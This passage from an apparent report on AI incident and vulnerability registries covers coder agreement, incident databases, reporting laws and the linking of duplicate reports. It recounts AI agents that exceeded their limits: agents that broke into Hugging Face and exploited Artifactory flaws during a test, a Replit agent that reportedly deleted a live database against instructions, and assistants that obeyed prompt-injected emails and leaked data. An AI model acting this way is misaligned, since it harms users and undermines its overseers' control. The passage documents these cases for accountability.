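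Kappa also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the coders again agree on 85 of 100, but both put only two in the class, A adds eight that B rejects, and B adds seven that A rejects. Kappa drops to 0.13, because nearly all their agreement is about prompts that obviously don't belong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two people agreed 83.3% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.34, because one answer was much more common than the other. The paper argues that kappa understated their agreement. A registry can reduce the problem by including plenty of near misses and prompts that belong to the class in the sample, and it should publish the full table alongside kappa.

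MLCommons reports agreement of 0.88 among nine reviewers, and FAR.AI reports a kappa of 0.80 between two annotators. Both figures measure agreement on whether an answer was harmful or a jailbreak had succeeded. They are not evidence for a taxonomy, because they don't show that people would put the same jailbreak in the same class.

*Agents of Chaos* measured how well two coders agreed on classes and reported a kappa of 0.75, but only for the 159 attacks that both had recorded in a comparable way. Before their lists were reconciled, the coders had identified 367 different attacks between them, and only 164 appeared on both lists. They differed partly because one coder missed attacks the other recorded, and partly because they made different decisions about whether to record something as one attack or several. A registry should therefore also test whether two people divide the same report into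 the same techniques.

Coders' disagreements are often more useful than their agreement score for improving a definition. If ten of the 15 disputed prompts replace letters with digits, the definition needs a sentence saying whether the class includes such prompts. The coders should then test the new definition on fresh prompts, because they have already discussed the old ones.

The proposal also needs a rule for splitting the class later. Suppose the encoding class grows to several hundred reports, and reviewers want to separate coded text from text hidden in images. The registry can create two narrower classes under the existing one and keep the old number for the whole group. It can add a narrower number to an old report if the evidence shows which one applies. The split should be based on how the prompts are built, and it should pass the same coding test. It should not be based on which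 models are vulnerable, because that could change with the next model release.

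## Recording safety incidents

An incident record describes a single event, whereas flaw and class numbers label problems that can recur. In the earlier example, the record would describe how a child fell ill after a parent followed the wrong dose from a clinic's medical chatbot.

When a parent reports that a chatbot gave them the wrong dose and their child became ill, nobody can rerun the event to check it. The parent may have seen the wrong dose even if a tester asks the chatbot the same question 200 times and always gets the right one. If the tester gets the wrong dose 12 times, the chatbot could have caused the illness, but the tests don't show that it did. Whoever keeps the record needs evidence of the event itself, such as the saved conversation, the child's medical notes and an account of what the parent did.

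AVID collects reproducible details about specific models and datasets, while people who run incident registries ask for sources. They also have to connect a particular system to a particular harm, which is never necessary for a vulnerability record.

EchoLeak, the prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got its CVE identifier without anyone having to establish whether an attacker had used it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists it as AIR-2025-0039 and marks it as "demonstrated", because no source documented harm to a customer. The registry marks AIR-2025-0061 as realised harm, because a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

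### What the AI Incident Database admits

The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best-known collections of AI incidents, opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide how to handle it.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the database's editors follow. The editors record publicly documented allegations without investigating whether each one is true. They look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and at least one source that clearly supports the date, the system and what went wrong. They also apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. For example, if a child is harmed by a medicine that a clinic's chatbot wrongly told a parent was safe, the case passes the test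 if the parent relied on that answer, but fails if the parent had already given the child the medicine.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power has caused a near harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually hasn't, because its safeguard worked. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on normally isn't an incident either.

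This is a low standard of proof, so an AIID number doesn't establish what happened. The editors add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to titles where the evidence calls for it, and saying that a system is implicated doesn't mean that it was the only cause or that its developer broke the law.

Each event has one number, and every source about it is attached as a separate report. If a newspaper covers the child's illness in March and the family sues in June, an article about the lawsuit becomes a second report under the same number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the database, explains that multiple reports provide multiple viewpoints on events, since people often disagree about how to describe them fairly. The database originally left incidents untitled because descriptions change as people learn more. Editors now write a title and a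 short neutral description for each incident. When they find two numbers for one event, they retire one and redirect it to the other.

### Issues, variants and events without edges

Some reports describe a danger but no event. By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but its editors hadn't recorded an incident because they were waiting for a known misidentification. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the issue, for an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. An issue is close to what the OECD calls a hazard. The new category let the editors keep such reports without deciding whether the system's mere existence already harmed people's rights.

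The opposite problem arises when a system fails in the same way again and again. If the checkpoint cameras misidentified 500 people, separate records would overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues called each later case a variant, meaning an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. They also proposed an identifier with room for variants:

$$\text{NAMESPACE:INCIDENT\#.VARIANT\#}$$

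Under this scheme, AIID:900.4 would be a variant of incident 900, and a plain 900 would still refer to the original incident. The namespace (here, AIID) identifies the issuer, as in GCVE's numbers, so a national database could start its own series.

Variants work less well when it is unclear where a harm begins and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies those that were hard to fit to the rules. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued for years because some children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the whole scandal, Incident 101, although each family's case could reasonably count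 as a separate incident.

Some harms can't be traced to individuals. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any single viewer suffered harm, but the editors accepted the incident because of the possible damage to society.

Editors also lack facts that only the company has, such as the model's exact configuration. Paeth and colleagues warn that mandatory reporting wouldn't fully solve this, since companies may not have kept adequate logs, and it is sometimes impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One of the AIID's add-on classification schemes handles this uncertainty by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the passage that supports it. By 2024, analysts had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, about a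 quarter of the total.

### Other collections and their rules

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software instead of human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. An event first labelled an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are about something that only might happen.

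Another model writes the summary and compares it with the ten most similar events in the monitor to decide whether to group them. The system collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit filed months after the child's illness could therefore become a second incident in AIM, though it would be only a second report in the AIID. The OECD also warns that it doesn't verify the news reports.

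*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) provides a standard set of questions for incident reports. The OECD intends it to give countries a common approach that they can adapt to their own laws. The reporting form has 29 fields, seven of them required, by Longpre and colleagues' count. The framework could help authorities compare reports, but it doesn't oblige anyone to file one.

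AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has human editors and a broader scope than the AIID. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and automated systems that may not be AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that both databases accept public submissions and rely mainly on news and trade media.

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is narrower, covering systems that act through tools or control machines and excluding ordinary text jailbreaks and deepfakes. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. The team began with 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and held back another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. One curator made the decisions, and a second person checked every record. The second person could see the first person's labels,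 so the check provides little evidence of whether two people working independently would classify a case the same way.

MITRE collects incidents through a form linked to its ATLAS collection of attacks. Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE shares reports with other organisations but offers no way to make them public. A company that wants to warn its peers quietly may prefer this, but outsiders can't cite or count the reports.

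| Collection | Size in 2026 | What gets in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Alleged harm or near harm from a specific event | Human editors |
| OECD AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | News events that fit the OECD's definitions | Language models |
| AIAAIC | No separate count; 2,872 incidents together with the AIID | Incidents and controversies, including non-AI automation | Human editors |
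| AIR | 487 records | Harms and demonstrations involving AI agents | A curator, with a second reviewer |
| MITRE | Not public | AI incidents that organisations report | MITRE |

The AIID and AIM totals come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the combined figure, and it pooled all three news-based databases in September 2026. It dropped AIM events in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that only AIM had. That is a third fewer than AIM's own total from earlier in the year, which suggests how much a total depends on the rules for counting incidents.

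### The same harm in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues tested the two largest collections by trying to find out how often, in 2024 and in 2025, chatbots had encouraged users in the United States to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search for matching records and inspected the results themselves.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching incidents | 2 | 12 |
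| OECD AIM, matching incidents | 8 | 77 |
| OECD AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

For 2025, AIM had more than six times as many matches as the AIID before the clean-up and a quarter as many as the AIID afterwards. Most of AIM's initial matches were repeated coverage of the same cases and their lawsuits, or general stories about chatbots and suicide.

The AIID's 12 matches weren't all single events either. Six described individual people, three described safety tests in which nobody was at risk, and three summarised a broader pattern. Counting only the individuals would give six cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in AIM.

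Adding up the people affected makes the comparison between years even less reliable. The search model estimated two harms in the AIID's 2024 records and between 10,014 and 110,025 in its 2025 records, but two pattern records account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms.

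### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

A rising incident count could mean that the technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three for chatbots and self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of web traffic and of the number of American users. They estimate that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of the roughly 4 million relevant conversations US users had in 2024, and in about 4 million of the roughly 12 million in 2025.

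The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. AIM's raw count rose almost tenfold over the same period. If the estimates are right, AIM gained nearly six times as many entries per bad response in 2025 as in 2024. This increase probably reflects lawsuits and press attention more than the chatbots' behavior.

The estimates are rough. They assume that people use every company's chatbot the way they use ChatGPT, and OpenAI measured its failure rates on especially difficult conversations, so the totals may be much too high. The trend is more believable, but the researchers' model gave only a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew. It gave a 10% chance that both were rising and left the rest unclassified.

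The share of harms recorded also varies enormously between kinds of harm. Before an event reaches a database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and keep a record. That record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If an event has a 90% chance of passing each of these six steps, it has about a 53% chance of reaching the database. If the chance at each step is 50%, the total drops to

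$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

A fatal crash involving a self-driving car in the United States is among the incidents most likely to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. People denied credit may never learn why, and journalists may never investigate. A database with a hundred crashes and no unfair credit scores is therefore poor evidence that crashes are the bigger problem.

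News-based collections favour English-language stories and large companies. The OECD acknowledges in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* that its analysis tracks media coverage, which shifts between subjects such as child safety and cyberattacks.

Even in AIR, a carefully checked collection, the share of records that involve realised harm (184 of 487, or 38%) depends almost entirely on how the cases became public.

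| How the case became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or supplier disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues say that their counts can't give failure rates. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations next month, the overall share of records involving realised harm would drop to about 27%, although AI agents would be no safer. One prolific publisher can also shift the share. Among records of generative systems that acted themselves, 24% involved realised harm, and this rose to 31% when the team left out the website that supplied the most cases.

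Companies rarely report incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the financial filings of the US-listed companies involved and found that the companies had disclosed only 33 in those filings. The comparison excludes companies that don't file, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

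### What the law makes companies report

Governments have begun to require reports, but the duties in the table apply only to certain systems or to the developers of the most capable models, so they don't cover most AI failures.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
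| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches or loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
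| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

High-risk systems in the EU include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for them. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those rules apply. The clinic's chatbot might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but a general chatbot that gave the same wrong dose probably wouldn't be.

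The general-purpose AI code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the third draft, which asked for details that news articles seldom contain, namely the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the model outputs that contributed.

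The American laws are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that both apply to only a handful of developers and cover only extreme events. Neither would require a report of the child's illness, even if the same chatbot had given a thousand parents the wrong dose, unless the harm became catastrophic. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specific to AI, so any such duty under Illinois' Senate Bill 315 would be newer than their survey.

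None of these laws creates a public record or public identifier for each incident. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no one is responsible for combining or publishing them. California keeps individual reports out of its public-records system, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and lawmakers an anonymised annual summary. From this summary, researchers will be able to learn roughly how many incidents the state reviewed, but probably not whether a particular incident is already in the AIID.

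### Confidential reports and public lessons

Companies have good reasons to want incident reports kept confidential. A useful report may include users' conversations, details of unfixed weaknesses and admissions that could help someone sue. If reports became public immediately, a company's lawyers would try to put as little in them as possible.

Financial filings suggest that this worry is realistic. US-listed companies must publish the risks that matter to investors, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents where the company's filings warned of that kind of risk both before and after the incident. In 746 of them (88%), the company left its warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that kind of risk. Filings are written for investors, so they are an imperfect test of how companies would write a safety report.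 But they show that a duty to disclose publicly can produce very little detail.

McGregor and colleagues explain that aviation in the United States separates accidents, which involve death, injury or substantial damage and must be reported, from lesser incidents, which are usually reported voluntarily. NASA runs a confidential system for voluntary reports and removes the names of those who file them. Like AIR, the system can't show how often problems occur, but it can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. McGregor and colleagues suggest a similar incentive for AI, in which a company that reports early avoids a penalty and the authorities decide afterwards whether the event was an incident.

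Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that when reports stay inside a company, outsiders can't analyse the causes or hold the developer accountable. Other companies may then repeat the mistake. Some evidence also suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and another in which AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after a public audit.

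CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and creating an agency to investigate incidents. An investigator could read the confidential logs and publish what other developers need to know. This would also help with attribution, since AIID editors have to rely on what journalists and courts reveal.

Regulators could keep the detailed reports secret and still publish a short entry for each serious incident, with an identifier, the date, the system, the type of harm and whether the investigation is still open. The entry for the clinic's chatbot wouldn't need to name the child or reproduce the conversation, but it would let another clinic that uses the same chatbot ask the supplier whether its own patients are at risk. Secrecy is easier to justify for near misses, because a company can often hide them completely and has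 little reason to report one if doing so brings bad publicity.

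## Linking duplicate and related reports

One event can produce several reports. If a clinic's chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose for a child, the parent may complain, a newspaper may report the child's illness, and a researcher who reads the story may test the model and report the flaw. Unless someone links the three reports, the registry will seem to hold three separate problems, and another clinic that finds only the news story won't learn that someone has already measured the flaw.

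### What each link should mean

"Related to" is the vaguest link a registry can offer between two reports. If a registry lists a flaw in a customer's AI assistant as related to one the developer has already fixed, the customer can't tell whether the fix covers both flaws or whether they merely affect the same product. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE data that shows how vulnerabilities combine, because two minor ones can together enable a serious attack.

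A registry could use seven narrower links, each with its own test.

| Link | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of | Two flaw records cover one flaw, or two incident records cover one event | Would one repair close both? Do the time, system and people harmed match? |
| Instance of | A flaw belongs to a numbered class | Does it meet the class's written definition? |
| Variant of | One attack is a modified form of another | Does it keep the mechanism and change only details, such as the language? |
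| Same cause as | Two flaws come from one fault | Has somebody traced both to the same component or training data? |
| Affects | A flaw exists in a particular configuration | Has somebody reproduced it there, or has the supplier confirmed it? |
| Contributed to | A flaw helped bring about an incident | Would the harm probably not have happened without it? |
| Supersedes | A newer record replaces an older one on a stated point | Does it correct or update the same claim? |

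Class and cause are easy to confuse. Two models that both obey instructions hidden in an email are instances of one class. They have the same cause only if both failures come from one fault, such as a set of training examples that both developers used. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to show this, so registries should use "same cause as" sparingly.

Every link is a claim that may be wrong, so it needs a source, a date and a confidence level. The source records who made the link and on what evidence. The date matters because a product that ran on an affected model in June may run on a different one in August. Three confidence levels would probably be enough. A registry might call a link confirmed if it has a successful rerun, matching logs or the supplier's admission, probable if several details match, and possible if only the descriptions are similar. A hospital might switch off a chatbot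 because of a confirmed "affects" link, but ask the supplier about a possible one.

### Checking a new report

When a report arrives, the registry's staff could follow five steps:

1. Search the existing records by affected configuration, then again by mechanism. A shared format such as FLARE-AI's makes this easier. The search should include records under embargo, because companies may already know about the flaw. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the July forum that organisations find vulnerabilities internally and then receive the same findings from outsiders months later.
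2. Rerun the new attack and its closest matches in the same configuration, where possible. For incidents, the staff should instead compare details that two events would hardly share by chance, such as an account name in a log.
3. Propose links, with the evidence and confidence level for each. Software can do much of this.
4. Have a person accept or reject each link, and keep a note of rejections so that the next search doesn't propose them again.
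5. If two records merge, keep both numbers and point the newer one to the older.

Success rates from the rerun can easily mislead people. Two attacks that both work 6% of the time may exploit different flaws, and attacks on the same flaw may succeed at different rates if they are worded differently. Repeating both attacks after a repair gives better evidence of whether they exploit the same flaw, and it also gives better evidence when staff decide whether to split a flaw number.

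Participants at the forum reported that AI tools had increased the number of duplicate reports and that removing duplicates was taking more of their time. Language models can help sort reports, but Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that they can misclassify findings or fail without any clear sign, so a person should make the final decision.

### Aliases between databases

Different databases often give the same flaw different identifiers. Software security databases link these with an alias, a record that two identifiers refer to the same vulnerability. For example, GCVE (2026) lists a vulnerability in axios, a JavaScript library, as both CVE-2026-42038 and GCVE-0-2026-42038, and cites GitHub's advisory GHSA-m7pr-hjqh-92cm. An alias lets a developer who gets a warning from GitHub find the same vulnerability in a scanner that uses CVE identifiers.

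Many databases share such links through the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format. GitHub, Ubuntu and the Rust programming language's advisory database all export records in it, according to OpenSSF's *OSV Schema*. The format originally had one field for aliases and another for related vulnerabilities. These fields caused trouble for Linux distributions, which repackage other people's software. Ubuntu, for example, may have one record for its own copy of a vulnerable program and another for the patch, as well as the original CVE record. OSV.dev's *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* explains that users found these records confusing, so the format gained an "upstream" field that points from the distribution's record to the original.

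AI registries need a similar distinction. The email assistant and the model it runs on have separate flaw numbers, so neither record is an alias of the other.

Aliases must be exact because if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. If one advisory covers two vulnerabilities and lists both CVE identifiers as aliases, software that applies this rule will treat the two vulnerabilities as identical. According to OpenSSF's *Releases*, the format's maintainers have clarified why publishers shouldn't use aliases for such bundles.

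One mistake can do a lot of damage. If a wrong alias joins two groups of ten records each, it creates

$$10 \times 10 = 100$$

false matches. In the bug report OSV.dev's *Always return the upstream aliases when no alias groups are generated*, a maintainer found that the software had skipped a whole group because it contained too many chained aliases. The likely reason was that a large number of advisories from the company Chainguard referred to the same CVE identifier. Dependency-Track, a program that uses OSV data to monitor software components, warns its users that publishers sometimes list merely related vulnerabilities as aliases.

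Go, a programming language with its own vulnerability database, has a program that follows existing aliases to find missing ones. The program also checks whether a person has marked an identifier as only related, so that people can limit the automatic matching.

Databases of AI failures have begun to overlap too. AVID's latest release includes 0DIN's jailbreak scans, as Majumdar explains, so one jailbreak can now have both an AVID and a 0DIN identifier. Listing the two identifiers as aliases would stop researchers from counting the jailbreak twice. AI Incident Database entries should almost never be listed as aliases of CVE entries, because they describe events rather than vulnerabilities. When a vulnerability helped cause an incident, its CVE entry should instead be linked to the incident as "contributed to".

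Storage for these links should allow for new databases. Dependency-Track replaced its alias table in February because the table had a fixed column for each source database, which made it hard to add sources, and had no way to prevent duplicate rows (nscuro, 2026, *ADR-014*).

### Five reports, three flaws and one leak

Suppose a registry receives these five reports in September:

- R-1: A researcher hides instructions in an email, and model A obeys them in 30 of 200 attempts.
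- R-2: She tries the same email on model B, from another developer, which obeys in 12 of 200.
- R-3: Somebody else translates the email into Spanish, and model A obeys in 26 of 200.
- R-4: A travel company reports that its booking assistant, which runs on model A, read an email from a stranger and sent him customers' passport details.
- R-5: A newspaper reports that an unnamed travel company has leaked passport details through an AI assistant.

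The staff give the technique a class number, C-1. Model A's flaw becomes F-1, with R-1 and R-3 as evidence, and model B's becomes F-2. The booking assistant has its own weakness, F-3, because it can send personal data to outsiders without anyone's approval. The leak becomes incident I-1. The newspaper story didn't name the company, so the staff first open a separate incident for it, I-2.

| Record | Link | Linked to | Source and date | Confidence |
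|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Instance of | C-1 | R-1, 2 September | Confirmed |
| F-2 | Instance of | C-1 | R-2, 2 September | Confirmed |
| R-3 | Variant of | R-1 | Registry's rerun, 9 September | Confirmed |
| F-1 | Affects | Booking assistant | Company's test, 16 September | Confirmed |
| F-3 | Affects | Booking assistant | Company's test, 16 September | Confirmed |
| F-3 | Contributed to | I-1 | Company's logs, 16 September | Confirmed |
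| F-1 | Contributed to | I-1 | Company's logs, 16 September | Probable |
| I-2 | Duplicate of | I-1 | Newspaper's reply, 18 September | Confirmed |

The link from F-1 to the leak is only probable, because the company deleted the stranger's email before anyone examined it. The logs record that the assistant read the email and then sent the data, but not what the email contained. F-1 and F-2 have no "same cause as" link because nobody knows why either model follows hidden instructions.

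If the company later finds that the leak affected 900 customers, not 400, its new statement will supersede only the customer count in R-4.

### What wrong matches cost

Wrongly merging two reports can hide a separate flaw. Suppose the staff had marked the Spanish email as a duplicate and discarded it. Model A's developer then adds a filter that cuts the English version's success rate from 30 in 200 to 1 in 200. The developer reports a large improvement, but nobody tests the Spanish version, which still works 26 times in 200. The "variant of" link reminds people to test both versions. If only the English one improves, the Spanish one needs its own flaw number.

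A missed duplicate usually does less harm. If I-2 had stayed separate, the registry would have counted two leaks instead of one, and two people might have investigated the same event.

People measure these errors with precision and recall. Suppose 100 new reports arrive, of which 20 repeat flaws already in the registry and 80 describe new ones. A matching program marks 16 as duplicates and is right about 12. Precision is the share of its matches that are right, and recall is the share of real duplicates that it finds:

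$$\text{precision} = \frac{12}{16} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%$$

If the registry accepts every match, it will hide four real flaws and open eight unnecessary records. These errors partly cancel, so it will open 84 new flaw records, close to the correct 80. A nearly correct total is therefore poor evidence that the matching is accurate.

The registry could set the program to suggest more matches. If it marked 45 reports as duplicates and 19 of them were, its recall would rise to 95% and its precision drop to 42%. That precision is far too low for merging records automatically, but it is reasonable for suggestions that a person reviews, who would have to reject 26 of them.

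### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The records of this intrusion show that matching reports can be hard even for a single, heavily covered event.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model was involved. OpenAI began investigating an alert on 19 July and at first saw no connection. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, this suggested that the companies might be investigating the same event. Hugging Face's investigation had also found one of OpenAI's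 server names and the same outside account that OpenAI had seen. These matches are strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same event, because each had collected the details separately.

OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to its models on 21 July. Its post supersedes Hugging Face's disclosure on which models were involved, but not on what Hugging Face found in its own systems.

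METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published one joint report in August. A program that collects web pages might count Redwood's announcement (Greenblatt, 2026) and beSpacific's partial copy (2026), both titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as separate investigations. The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis, so agreement between the joint report and OpenAI's is weaker confirmation than the agreement between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

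The AI Incident Database gave the intrusion a single number, 1604. On 24 November, *Incident 1604* (2026) listed 12 reports, including the first accounts from both companies, but not OpenAI's technical report or the joint report by METR and Redwood. Under "Similar Incidents", the page links to a case from September in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted users' images to outside sites, with no explanation of what the two cases have in common. Somebody would have to investigate both to determine whether they had the same cause. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and trace how the behaviour arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder.

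The OECD's automatic monitor did worse, creating at least nine entries about the intrusion between 20 July and 27 August. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes an attack by an unidentified agent. A day later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the same attack and names OpenAI. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, more than a week after it happened. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as an accident during tests of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent.

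Seven of the nine entries cover only this intrusion and should be merged into one record. The other two also cover other events, which merging all nine would hide. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) adds months of activity inside OpenAI, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds incidents involving Meta and Anthropic. Incidents can be separate even when they involve the same company and site. For example, OpenAI's agents also used Hugging Face without permission in late May, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

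The monitor's four-day limit on grouping articles probably explains many of the duplicates, because details of the intrusion kept emerging for weeks. One unusual event can't show how accurate the monitor is overall, and looking only at duplicates leaves out the articles it grouped correctly.

The intrusion has no CVE identifier, but the vulnerabilities that the agents exploited could have them. These were previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) connects them to the incident but doesn't give their CVE identifiers. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes list eight CVE records credited to OpenAI staff. Some of the eight may not have contributed to the intrusion, because a company that examines a product after an attack may find other vulnerabilities too.

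Some public records connect the vulnerabilities to the intrusion. A Dutch government advisory, NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), cites OpenAI's post about the intrusion but labels it only "Reference", which shows little more than that the two are related. NVD's *CVE-2026-66014 Detail* describes one of the Artifactory vulnerabilities without mentioning the intrusion, and Incident 1604 lists no CVE identifiers.

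The most useful link, from a particular CVE record to the intrusion, seems to be missing. SecureLayer7, a security company, noted that no supplier had publicly matched any CVE identifier to a step of the attack. OpenAI's later technical report connects CVE-2026-66384 to its agents' behaviour, but only in attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says those attacks did not contribute to the intrusion, so a program that linked every CVE identifier in the report to Incident 1604 would wrongly include CVE-2026-66384.

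Matching reports by product would also fail. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns that attackers are exploiting CVE-2026-82329, another Artifactory vulnerability, but doesn't connect it to the July event.

Customers who have installed all of JFrog's fixes don't need the CVE identifiers for this case to protect themselves. But researchers studying which kinds of vulnerability AI agents exploit can't count the case properly until OpenAI or JFrog publishes those identifiers.

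## Publishing an advisory when no complete fix exists

After a registry's staff link the reports about a flaw, the supplier still has to tell its customers what to do. For the file-sharing bug, the supplier only had to tell them to install version 4.2.7. The company that sells the email assistant may have only a filter that stops most hostile messages, and its customers need to know how many still get through.

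### A patch and a partial remedy

OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* defines a standard machine-readable format for software advisories. Suppliers can use it to identify the affected product by version, version range, patch level or service pack. Customers of the email assistant can't see any of these. The table compares the advisory for the server with one for the assistant.

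| Field | File-sharing server | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 4.0 to 4.2.6 | No visible version, so the company gives dates, access route, settings and tools |
| Reproduction | One request returns the forbidden file every time | 12 failures in 200 attempts |
| Severity | CVSS 7.5 (high) | CVSS 6.5 (medium) if the assistant can send mail without approval |
| Remedy | Version 4.2.7 removes the mistake | A filter blocks most hostile messages, but the model still obeys the rest |
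| Status | Fixed in 4.2.7 | Reduced, with the date of the test |
| User action | Install 4.2.7 | Nothing to install, but users can turn on approval for outgoing mail |

Advisories for AI failures often lack the details customers need to assess a partial fix. The CERT Coordination Center's 2025 note on two chatbot jailbreaks, for example, gave no versions, success rates or dates for the suppliers' changes. Customers couldn't tell from the note whether their chatbot had been changed or how much the change had helped.

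The usual terms for remedies also fit poorly. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* describes a part of CVSS that distinguishes official fixes, which eliminate the vulnerability, from temporary fixes and unofficial workarounds. A supplier's permanent filter that stops most attacks fits none of these categories.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

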